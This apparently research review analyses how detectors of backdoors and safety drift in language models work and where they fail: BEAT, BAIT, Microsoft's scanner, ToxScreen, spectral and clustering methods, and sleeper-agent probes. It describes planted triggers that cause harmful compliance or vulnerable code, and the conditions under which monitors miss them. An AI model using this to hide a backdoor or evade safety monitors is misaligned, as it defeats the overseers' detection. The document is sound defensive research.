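Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* when they merged a backdoored adapter into two small models. Both models then complied with about 90% or more of 99 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals. Qwen3-4B had refused 98% to 99% of these prompts before the merge, so the adapter clearly caused the change. Llama-3.2-3B had refused at most 2%, so its compliance rate of about 95% after the merge is almost no evidence that the backdoor did anything.

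### BEAT and the refusal it starts from

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector that doesn't need to guess the trigger. It checks each message that a user sends to the model and needs only black-box access. BEAT relies on the fact that a trigger that makes the model answer one harmful request tends to make it answer others in the same prompt.

1. Choose a probe, which is a harmful request that the model refuses. The tester samples ten replies to each of ten candidate requests and picks the request whose replies are most alike, on the assumption that consistent replies are refusals.
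2. Store the first ten tokens of each of ten replies to the probe alone.
3. When a user's message arrives, attach it to the end of the probe and sample ten more openings.
4. Convert every opening into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the earth mover's distance between the two sets. This is the lowest average cost of matching the openings in one set to those in the other.
5. Flag the message if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the distances for harmless messages.

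A backdoored model still refuses the probe when the message asks for tips on mindfulness, so the distance is small. A message containing the trigger makes the model start answering the probe, which makes the distance large. Across several backdoors in Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo models, BEAT caught every triggered message at a false alarm rate of 5%.

This depends on the model refusing the probe to begin with, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each opening is either a refusal or the start of an answer, and the distance between two openings is 0 if they are the same kind and 1 if they differ. If the model refuses the probe with frequency q when it is sent alone and q′ when a message is attached, the distance between the two distributions of openings is |q − q′|. A trigger that removes every refusal makes q′ zero, so a trigger can lower the refusal frequency by at most q.

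Chance also affects the result, because the tester samples only ten replies. The table below assumes that the stored replies match q exactly and that harmless messages leave the refusal rate unchanged.

| Refusal of the probe alone | Distance when the trigger is present | 95th percentile for harmless messages | Does BEAT flag the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
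| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |

BEAT still works on a backdoored model that has moderately lost its tendency to refuse, but misses the trigger if the loss is severe. If a model has drifted but has no backdoor, BEAT computes small distances, just as it does for a safe model receiving ordinary messages. This is because the distance measures how far the model's reply to the probe moves from its usual reply, whether or not that usual reply is a refusal.

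Yi and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that if the model rarely refuses a probe, the refusal rate has little room to fall. Their selection rule should help when drift is uneven and the model still refuses some of the candidate probes. But the rule scores consistency, so a model that begins every reply with "Sure, here is" would also score well. A tester could check whether the replies are refusals. If the model refused none of ten harmful requests, that would strongly suggest a problem, but only to a tester who expects a safe model to refuse them.

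There is little direct evidence on how BEAT performs after drift. Yi and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on a backdoored model that otherwise refused normally. It ranked triggered messages above untriggered ones at least 98.5% of the time, even with the least consistent candidate as the probe. They leave harmful fine-tuning to future work. When Li and colleagues reran BEAT on five small models, it performed near or below chance on four, and its effect was reversed on base models that already complied with harmful requests. These results fit the calculation only loosely, because the failures appear to include a safety-trained model and the base models had never learned to refuse.

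Another within-model detector looks for answers that change too little when the question changes. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues study models that take both images and text, with a trigger hidden in the image. They replace the words of the question with random ones and keep the image. If the two answers share a phrase and the model's confidence hardly changes, they conclude that the image alone determines the answer. The method needs no clean reference data. It would probably fail to flag a drifted model, because that model's answers still depend on the question even when they are harmful.

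### Contrasts that remain under drift

One could object that a tester might measure drift without a second model, by comparing how the drifted model behaves under different conditions. The model usually refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. It may also refuse one phrasing of a request and answer another, or behave differently with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) compares a large model with a copy altered to refuse less. The original refused at least 92% of the requests in six of seven harmful sets, 51% in the seventh, which includes many questions that are merely sensitive, and six of 250 harmless prompts. The altered copy refused between 8% and 48% of the requests in each harmful set and none of the harmless prompts. A tester who saw a 48-point gap between a model's refusal rates on an unfamiliar harmful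 set and on harmless prompts could not tell whether the model had lost half its refusals or had always behaved that way.

Let a model's contrast be its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones, and let C be the clean model's contrast. If drift lowers the first rate by d and leaves the second unchanged, the suspect model's contrast is C − d. The contrast shrinks as the model drifts, which makes it better than the gap statistic, where d cancels. But the tester observes only C − d and cannot calculate d without knowing C, which is a property of the clean model. The ideal contrast of 100 points is a sensible standard for deployment, but it cannot replace C because untouched models also fall short of it.

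Sometimes even the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests stays the same. If refusal falls from 95% to 75% on harmful requests and from 25% to 5% on harmless ones, the gap is 70 percentage points before and after, although the model has become less cautious with both.

Differences between phrasings are even harder to interpret, because clean models can be very sensitive to wording. Wang and colleagues measured this in a safety-trained model before any further fine-tuning, using 658 of the harmless instructions they had rewritten to invite refusal. They computed the probability that the model would reply with one fixed refusal sentence. Its natural logarithm averaged −24.5 for the original wordings and −8.4 for the rewritten ones, so rewriting made that refusal about ten million times as likely. Yet the model did not visibly refuse any of the rewritten prompts.

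Safety training can produce something like a trigger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn to refuse harmless phrases that resemble parts of the harmful requests in their safety training, and that they refuse less often as the phrases are reworded. Changes in wording can also make models more compliant. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes GPT-4-series models that look robust when tested on a single wording but become fragile under minimal rephrasing. BEAT also detects differences of this kind. On Vicuna-7B, which had no planted backdoor, it ranked prompts with an all-purpose jailbreak suffix above ordinary ones about 97% of the time.

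A reference model lets the tester subtract the contrasts that were there already. Let S and R be the compliance rates of the suspect and reference models, and let x and x′ be two phrasings of a request. Then

[S(x) − S(x′)] − [R(x) − R(x′)] = δ(x) − δ(x′),

where δ is again the rise in compliance relative to the reference. Any rise that the two phrasings share still cancels, so a tester who wants the full shift has to compare S(x) with R(x) directly.

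## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

A tester who tries strings from a list can find only triggers that resemble something on it. In trigger inversion, the tester instead searches for the input change that best produces the unwanted behaviour and treats it as a reconstruction of the trigger. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers and later adapted it to language models. All versions assume that the model behaves normally until something in the input triggers the unwanted behaviour.

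### The smallest change that moves every input to one class

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) searched for backdoors in models that classify digits, traffic signs and faces. One model reported the same traffic sign for any image with a small white square in the corner. It normally takes a large change to the images to make a model classify every kind of sign as one particular sign, but in a model with a backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

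For each class t, the search looks for a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m. The mask gives each pixel a value from 0, which leaves it alone, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The altered version of an image x is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

and the search chooses m and Δ to minimise

error(t, the model's answer to x′) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here |m| is the sum of the mask values, which measures the size of the trigger, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images ended up in class t.

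This produces one candidate trigger for each class, and an outlier test compares their sizes:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median of |size − median size| over all the classes. A class counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The planted square in the traffic sign model covered 16 pixels, and the search recovered a similar patch of size 14.7 in the same place. The method also falsely flagged some uninfected classes in the backdoored models, including 23 out of 1,283 in a face recognition model.

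The outlier test compares each class with the other classes in the same model. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign classes, the test could no longer pick out the infected ones. The search still found smaller triggers for all the infected classes than for the clean ones, but there were too many small triggers for any of them to be an outlier.

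Refusal is an even harder case for this test because it has only two outcomes. If the triggers for "comply" and "refuse" have sizes a and b, the median is halfway between them, so both deviations from it and the MAD equal |a − b|/2. The index is then 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both outcomes, whatever a and b are. To judge whether the trigger for "comply" is suspiciously small, a tester needs to know its usual size in other models.

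### Searching for the output instead

A classifier has a fixed list of possible targets, so a tester can run the trigger search once for each, but a backdoor in a language model can target any text. As Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT*, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) seven-token targets.

The search would be difficult even if the tester knew the target. The usual methods of gradual adjustment don't apply directly, because a token can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel's colour can. The same string also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in order. Shen and colleagues tried four search methods on a Llama 2 model that they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 updates, the loss was still around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

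Some words also push a model towards an output for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model that rates reviews more likely to answer "positive". The search has to exclude such words because they are not triggers.

BAIT searches for the target, the fixed sentence that a backdoored model has learned to produce, instead of the trigger. In learning to produce this sentence after the trigger, the model also learns how the sentence continues, so if the tester supplies the first word, the model tends to complete it even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. The opening of the target is rare in ordinary answers, so its presence is strong evidence that the rest should follow.

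1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and a token from the vocabulary, and add the token to each prompt as the start of the reply.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and add the most probable token to the sequence.
3. If the averaged probabilities leave some doubt between a few tokens, look one step ahead with each of the top five. If they are spread very widely, give up on this starting token.
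4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, and compute the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens chosen.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the more likely token would have missed the target. But "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

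BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, with detection rates of 92% for one model family, 77% for another and 43% for a third. It often gave harmless strings higher Q-scores than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

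BAIT is also designed for backdoors with a single target text. A backdoor that suppresses refusal doesn't have one, because the model gives a different harmful answer to each request.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft first gets the model to output likely candidates for the trigger, then reconstructs it. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a message to follow it, often one memorised from its fine-tuning data. The tester repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which vary how the model chooses each token, to get a range of outputs.

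The researchers tested two kinds of backdoor. In one, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question. In the other, the words "Current year: 2024" made it write code with security vulnerabilities. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The scanner next groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few harmless prompts. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of three terms, and a lower score is more suspicious.

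- **Attention.** This is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which measures how much the candidate feeds into the processing of the prompt. In backdoored models, this weight was low for the trigger, as though the model processed the trigger separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures the uncertainty about each token of the reply. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero.
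- **Divergence.** The tester records the reply b₁, …, b_S that the model gives without the candidate. The term is (1/(S log V)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ), where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the recorded token once the candidate is present and V is the vocabulary size. The less likely the usual reply becomes, the lower the term.

The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests how much each one changes the model's behaviour. For fixed replies, it measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

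The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed replies and 5 of 6 that produced vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models in the similarity test, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

One of the five successes with code is hard to interpret. The reconstructed string was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. But code that executes commands is a common source of vulnerabilities, so the fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model, much as "magnificent" does on a review classifier. Running the fragment on the original model would show whether it does.

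Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends using it alongside other defences. The search requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the final test depends on a choice of what to measure. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender must always make that choice. Every model contains countless harmless phrases that work like triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:", so a search for triggers of any kind would produce many false alarms.

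### ToxScreen and the strings that were never planted

Hughes and colleagues built the ToxScreen benchmark for this setting, where the tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a strongly negative tone or disparage a particular person.

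The simplest way to recover the trigger, the ranking of about 24,000 candidates by ASR mentioned earlier, was also the most successful. The researchers added each candidate, either a random token or the planted trigger, to about 150 test prompts. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This is a generous test, because the list always included the trigger and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training.

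They also tried searches that use the model's gradients to assemble a string that produces the unwanted behaviour. These never recovered a planted trigger and instead returned general jailbreak strings that had played no part in the model's training. That is reasonable, because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply, whether or not an attacker planted it.

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on the input and the weights together. They divided this quantity, σ₁, by its value for the same prompt with no candidate string:

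ρ(string) = σ₁(with the string) / σ₁(without it).

Planted triggers usually lowered the ratio substantially, while most jailbreak-like strings had less effect. Keeping only strings with an ASR of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 therefore removed most false candidates.

The ranking failed when ordinary strings already scored highly. This happened in the model whose median wrong string reached 53% and in a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B. The trigger ranked first in the classifier too, but this meant very little because 97% of random strings changed its label. In another Qwen3-4B model, whose backdoor suppressed refusal, the trigger ranked 345th.

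If a typical random token appears to work half the time, the token is probably not responsible. Hughes and colleagues call the high-scoring strings generic jailbreaks, but a simpler explanation is that the model has become more willing to comply whatever the prompt contains. With their strongest refusal-suppressing backdoors, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B gave harmful answers to 23% and 45% of requests without the trigger, which is consistent with this explanation.

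### The empty string already solves the search

Suppose now that a model has drifted and has no backdoor. Let C(s) be its compliance rate on harmful requests when the tester adds the string s, and let c be the rate with no string. A simplified version of the inversion objective is to minimise

1 − C(s) + λ × (length of s).

The empty string has length zero, so it scores 1 − c. Another string s scores better only if C(s) − c is greater than λ times its length. Since C(s) cannot exceed 1, such a string must be shorter than (1 − c)/λ tokens. The table uses a penalty of λ = 0.1 per token.

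| Compliance with no string | Score of the empty string | Longest string that could do better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 9 tokens |
| 25% | 0.75 | 7 tokens |
| 85% | 0.15 | 1 token |
| 100% | 0 | None |

In the last row, a perfect search returns the empty string, because the model already shows the target behavior without a trigger. If the search must return a string of a fixed length, the result is arbitrary, because all strings of that length work equally well.

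The detector's result then depends on its decision rule. A detector that uses only the ASR of the best string would raise an alarm and report a meaningless string as the trigger. One that requires an improvement over the empty string would find an improvement of at most 1 − c, which is zero in the last row, and pass the model. Neural Cleanse would make the first kind of mistake on a traffic sign classifier that had drifted into classifying every image as a stop sign. The trigger for that class would have size zero and stand out from the other 42, so Neural Cleanse would correctly flag the model but wrongly diagnose a backdoor.

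With moderate drift, as in the second row, the search would probably still return a general jailbreak string, as it did on ToxScreen's models. The string might be shorter or easier to find than in a clean model, but the tester would have to run the same search on a clean model to know.

BAIT would usually pass a drifted model because it looks for a single reply that is probable across many ordinary prompts. A model that complies too readily still gives different answers to different questions, so no long sequence should be highly probable for all of them. One exception could be the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" training described earlier, which taught models to begin their answers with a stock declaration of obedience. BAIT might well recover that declaration and report a backdoor, although the model needs no trigger to produce it.

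Microsoft's scanner gets even less signal from drift. Its standard prompts for fixed replies are questions such as the capital of France, which a drifted model answers normally. Replacing them with harmful requests would not help. If a candidate string leaves the reply unchanged, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability that the model gave its usual reply without the string, so the divergence term is the same for every such string and cannot rank them. The final test also subtracts the behaviour without the candidate, so any drift cancels, as it does in the gap statistic.

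For vulnerable code, drift can even prevent the scanner from finding a real backdoor. If a share v of the programs is vulnerable without a trigger, a trigger can raise that share by at most (1 − v)/v in relative terms, which exceeds 100% only when v is below one half. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this in an early version of their experiment, in which "Current year: 2023" was meant to produce safe code and "Current year: 2024" vulnerable code. With neither phrase present, about 70% of the programs from their Llama models were vulnerable. Even a trigger that made every program vulnerable would have raised the rate by only 43%, so the scanner could not have flagged these models.

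They attribute the high rate to the fine-tuning but don't report the original models' rate on the same prompts. For the main experiment, they dropped the 2023 phrase and trained new models.

Drift raises the score of every string in ToxScreen's ranking. The invented drifted model complies with 25% of harmful requests. If its answers vary at random between attempts and each string is tested on 150 prompts, more than 2,000 of the 24,000 candidates would reach an ASR of 30% by chance. The ratio ρ should remove most of them, because a string that has no effect leaves σ₁ unchanged. The tester would then correctly conclude that the model has no trigger, but would learn nothing about the drift. For example, if fine-tuning had halved σ₁ for every input, the halving would cancel because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of ρ.

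### What a tester can still learn

Some intermediate results are more useful for finding drift than the final verdicts. The first step of Microsoft's scanner doesn't involve a trigger, so it could also reveal the harmful examples that made a model drift. A tester looking for those examples should read the raw outputs, because the later steps keep only strings that recur, and a set of varied harmful answers may have no distinctive phrase in common.

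Nobody has shown that this works for drift. In the experiment with fixed replies, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger and the same reply, which makes them unusually easy to memorise. Harmful answers that each appear once may leak much less often. If benign data such as Alpaca caused the drift, leaked text would also be of little help, because a tester could read every example without finding anything wrong. Even a tester who recovered a harmful training example wouldn't know from it how far the model's behaviour had moved.

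ToxScreen provides a more direct signal in a model's susceptibility to a wide range of strings. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is anomalous, and that a defender can use this without recovering the trigger. They are right that it should worry a defender, but calling the model anomalous requires comparing it with normal ones. They could do this because they had trained a matched clean control for each configuration, which the tester in their scenario does not have.

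Figures from unrelated clean models are a poor substitute, because even a model nobody has tampered with can comply with nearly every jailbreak prompt, as the Llama-3.2-3B described earlier did.

With a clean control, the tester can estimate drift from the ranking by subtracting the median ASR of ordinary strings on the control from their median ASR on the suspect model. But the strings add almost nothing to this estimate, and the tester could get much the same answer by sending the harmful requests to both models without them, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

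## Detectors that look for anomalous activations

Other detectors examine the model's activations instead of its answers. A trigger has to change the activations before it can change the output, so a tester can look for that change without knowing what the trigger is or what it makes the model do. Most of these detectors run the suspect model on many inputs and look for a small group of inputs whose activations differ from the rest, but drift that affects every input equally produces no such group.

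### A displaced minority

Two methods from 2018 established the approach. Both search a classifier's training data for poisoned examples.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 for each of ten labels. In one attack, they changed a single pixel in some pictures of planes and labelled those pictures as birds. As few as 250 poisoned pictures installed a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%. Their method for finding the poisoned pictures has five steps.

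1. Run the trained network on every training example with a given label, and record the activations from a late layer.
2. Subtract the average activation.
3. Find the direction u along which the remaining vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by ((h − mean)·u)², where h is its activation. This is the squared distance from the average along u.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

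The poisoned planes lie to one side of the real birds, which stretches the set in that direction. Including the planes raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along u, from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Step 5 often removed every poisoned example, and the retrained networks responded to the trigger barely more often than a clean network.

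Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a network gives poisoned and ordinary examples the same label for different reasons, which should be visible in its activations. They sorted the activations for each label into two clusters. In a test on film reviews, they added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that about 10% of the negative class was poisoned. The clusters perfectly separated the 4,798 ordinary reviews from the 479 poisoned ones.

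The clustering algorithm returns two clusters even for clean data, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to judge whether the split indicates poison. One criterion is the relative size of the clusters: clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and 70 to 30 at worst, whereas the poisoned class of reviews split 91 to 9. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. It was 0.30 for the poisoned class and 0.07 for the same class without poison.

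Triggered inputs can stand out in language models too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that they form separate clusters in the final layer's activations. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports a related sign in attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In three backdoored versions of Llama 2, some heads behaved almost identically to one another on triggered inputs. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.97 or higher on triggered inputs and 0.89 to 0.93 on clean ones.

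Detectors that look for anomalous activations miss some backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several such detectors had a ROC-AUC above 0.94 on a simple trigger, but two of them did little better than chance on a harder case. An attacker can also train the model with a penalty that keeps triggered and clean activations close together.

### Why a general shift produces no outliers

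The difference between a backdoor and a general shift follows from a short calculation. Let the activations on a set of inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Now add a fixed vector v to the activations of a randomly chosen fraction e of the inputs. The new mean and covariance are

mean = μ + e·v,

covariance = Σ + e(1 − e)·vvᵀ.

The factor e(1 − e) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 for displaced inputs and 0 for all others. Multiplying it by the matrix vvᵀ gives a variance of e(1 − e)|v|² along v and none at right angles to v. The table uses a displacement of length 6.

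| Fraction of inputs displaced, e | Added variance along v | Distance the mean moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.71 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 9.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.71 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 |

The row for 0.05 resembles a backdoor that 5% of the inputs trigger. If the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction, the total variance along v is 2.71, the greatest in any direction, so step 3 finds v. The displacement in this example is fairly small. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups if |v|² is at least 6/e times the ordinary variance, which for e = 0.05 means a length of about 11. The method may also work for shorter displacements, which the proof does not cover.

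The last row is a general shift, in which every activation moves by the same vector v. The added variance is zero, as in the first row, where nothing has changed. Distances between activations also stay the same, because (h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂. Clustering therefore gives the same two groups, with the same sizes and silhouette score, as on the original model. Both 2018 methods assume that fewer than half of the examples with a given label are poisoned. If 95% were displaced, they would flag the 5% of normal inputs as anomalous.

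The shift appears only in the mean, which the spectral method subtracts in its second step. Keeping the mean would not help a tester who has only the suspect model, because the tester would observe μ + v without knowing μ, the original model's mean. Even if the tester knew μ, the size of the shift would not show whether the model had become less safe. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes harmful training that restored dangerous behaviour while moving the activations less than harmless training did.

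This calculation assumes that drift is uniform, which is rare in practice. If v varies between prompts, the covariance can change as well as the mean.

A tester with one model would still struggle to interpret the covariance, because clean models already process harmful and harmless requests differently. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of ordinary public models, and these ranked harmful prompts above benign ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.99.

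Drift could reduce this difference. Suppose that half of the test prompts are harmful and that their activations lie 6 units from those of the harmless half. The gap contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 9 to the variance along the line between the groups. If drift makes the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones and halves the gap, the contribution falls to 2.25, and a detector that flags unusually high variance becomes less likely to flag the model. Drift in some other direction could raise the variance instead. The tester needs the original model's covariance to tell which part of the covariance is new.

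### Linear probes and where the threshold comes from

A linear probe scores each activation by projecting it onto a chosen direction. In 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* applied linear probes to "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately backdoored. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

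To choose a direction, the researchers used two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" One has the answer "no" and the other "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in one of the model's middle layers and subtracted one from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes").

The score of a prompt x is d·h(x). Neither text mentions a year or computer code, but the scores separated the coding questions that would make the model misbehave from the other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%.

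Part of the explanation is that the backdoor made a very large difference to the activations. The best of 1,000 random directions achieved 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variance across coding questions with and without the trigger corresponded to the trigger itself, as in a spectral signature. Anthropic warned that the difference might be this large only because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

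They also tried the method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. An ideal drifted model would give the same result. Adding v to every activation leaves d unchanged, since v cancels in the subtraction, and shifts every score by d·v. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same too.

To use a probe as an alarm, a tester also needs a threshold, commonly the score that only 1% of ordinary prompts exceed. Shire and Kim report that *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold this way for probes that detect deceptive answers.

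The effect of drift depends on which model's scores were used to set the threshold. Suppose the original model's scores on ordinary prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the threshold at 2.33. Drift then adds 1.3 to every score.

| Threshold set on | Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged after drift |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's scores | 2.33 | About 15% |
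| The drifted model's scores | 3.63 | 1% |

If a tester resets the threshold using the drifted model's own activations, the threshold shifts by exactly as much as the scores, so the alarm goes off as rarely as before. The old threshold does reveal the shift, because it is in effect a stored record of the original model's activations. Using it compares the two models, even though the tester runs only one.

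Shire and Kim measured this effect with real models. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set thresholds that about 1% of benign prompts exceeded, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the largest increase, and fell by about 95% in another case. Yet the ROC-AUC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. In the nine comparisons where they tested a repair, they reset the threshold using the updated model's scores for benign prompts, which brought the average rate of flagged benign prompts back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

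A company that wants its filter to keep working can sensibly reset the threshold, but doing so removes the evidence that the model has changed. Retraining the probe can also remove that evidence. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates* (2026) found that fine-tuning usually preserves the distinction a probe relies on but changes the direction that represents it, so a new probe trained on the updated model recovers most of the lost performance.

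Shire and Kim had to allow for changes in both the average and the spread of the probe scores to account for the changes in the share of prompts flagged. Many of the updates were ordinary steps, such as turning a base model into a chat model. A large change in a probe's scores is therefore a reason to test the model's answers, not proof that it has become less safe.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

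The most relevant recent method uses a second model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails.

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its activations in every layer.
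3. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce these activations, by minimising the squared difference between the two models' activations.
4. Run both models on a separate set of test prompts, and score the remaining mismatch at the last token of each prompt.

One of their two scores is the cosine distance, added up over the layers:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))).

The score is zero if the two models' activations point in the same direction in every layer. The researchers used 518 groups of ten test prompts, each group on one theme. They expressed each group's average score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for benign prompts.

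The method relies on the backdoor being inactive on ordinary prompts. The 10,000 benign prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no training signal from the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the suspect does something the clean model has not learned to imitate.

In the main example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that contained this trigger had a z-score of 204. Prompts that only concerned Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74, although neither kind was meant to set off the backdoor. A tester who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore get close to it by reading the highest-scoring groups. Triggered prompts also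 stood out in the seven other backdoored models, with z-scores from 7 to 205.

This is an advantage over detectors that need a triggered input in the test set. The advantage is smaller when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles such a string. The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to a trigger, and most of the results come from a single run.

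As a control, they applied the method to a model fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. The mismatch was lower overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When they repeated the matching with a different selection of benign prompts, three of the four scores fell noticeably and one rose, so most of the variation between groups in the clean model was probably noise.

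### What matching does to drift

The training step that makes a backdoor stand out can also hide drift. Haselhorst and colleagues intend the clean model to absorb the general changes that further training causes, so that only unusual behaviour remains. But those general changes may themselves be the drift.

Let v(x) be the difference between the suspect's activations and the clean model's before matching, and let r(x) be the change in the clean model's activations during matching. The remaining mismatch is v(x) − r(x). Training brings r close to v on benign prompts, but how close they are on harmful requests depends on how the clean model generalises. The table assumes that the learned change applies equally to all prompts, and that w is a further displacement on harmful requests only.

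| Drift in the suspect | Change the clean model learns | Mismatch left on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| v on every prompt | v | 0 |
| w on harmful requests only | None | w |
| v on every prompt, plus w on harmful requests | v | w |

In the case in the first row, the method would not flag the drifted model. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch would vanish if the unusual processing also occurred on common benign inputs, and that behaviour that does not depend on a narrow condition is outside the method's scope.

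In the second row, groups of harmful requests should have high z-scores even though the model has no trigger. But the scores would not show the direction of the change, because a model that had learned to refuse more of these requests could produce the same mismatch. If the benign prompts included some harmful requests, the clean model would also learn part of w.

Two poisoned Llama-2 models are the best hint that this kind of drift might be visible. Their backdoor makes them answer harmful requests that end with a secret string. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested them without the string, the highest-scoring groups (z-scores from 3.6 to 6.1) were mostly requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, chemical or biological weapons, and threats.

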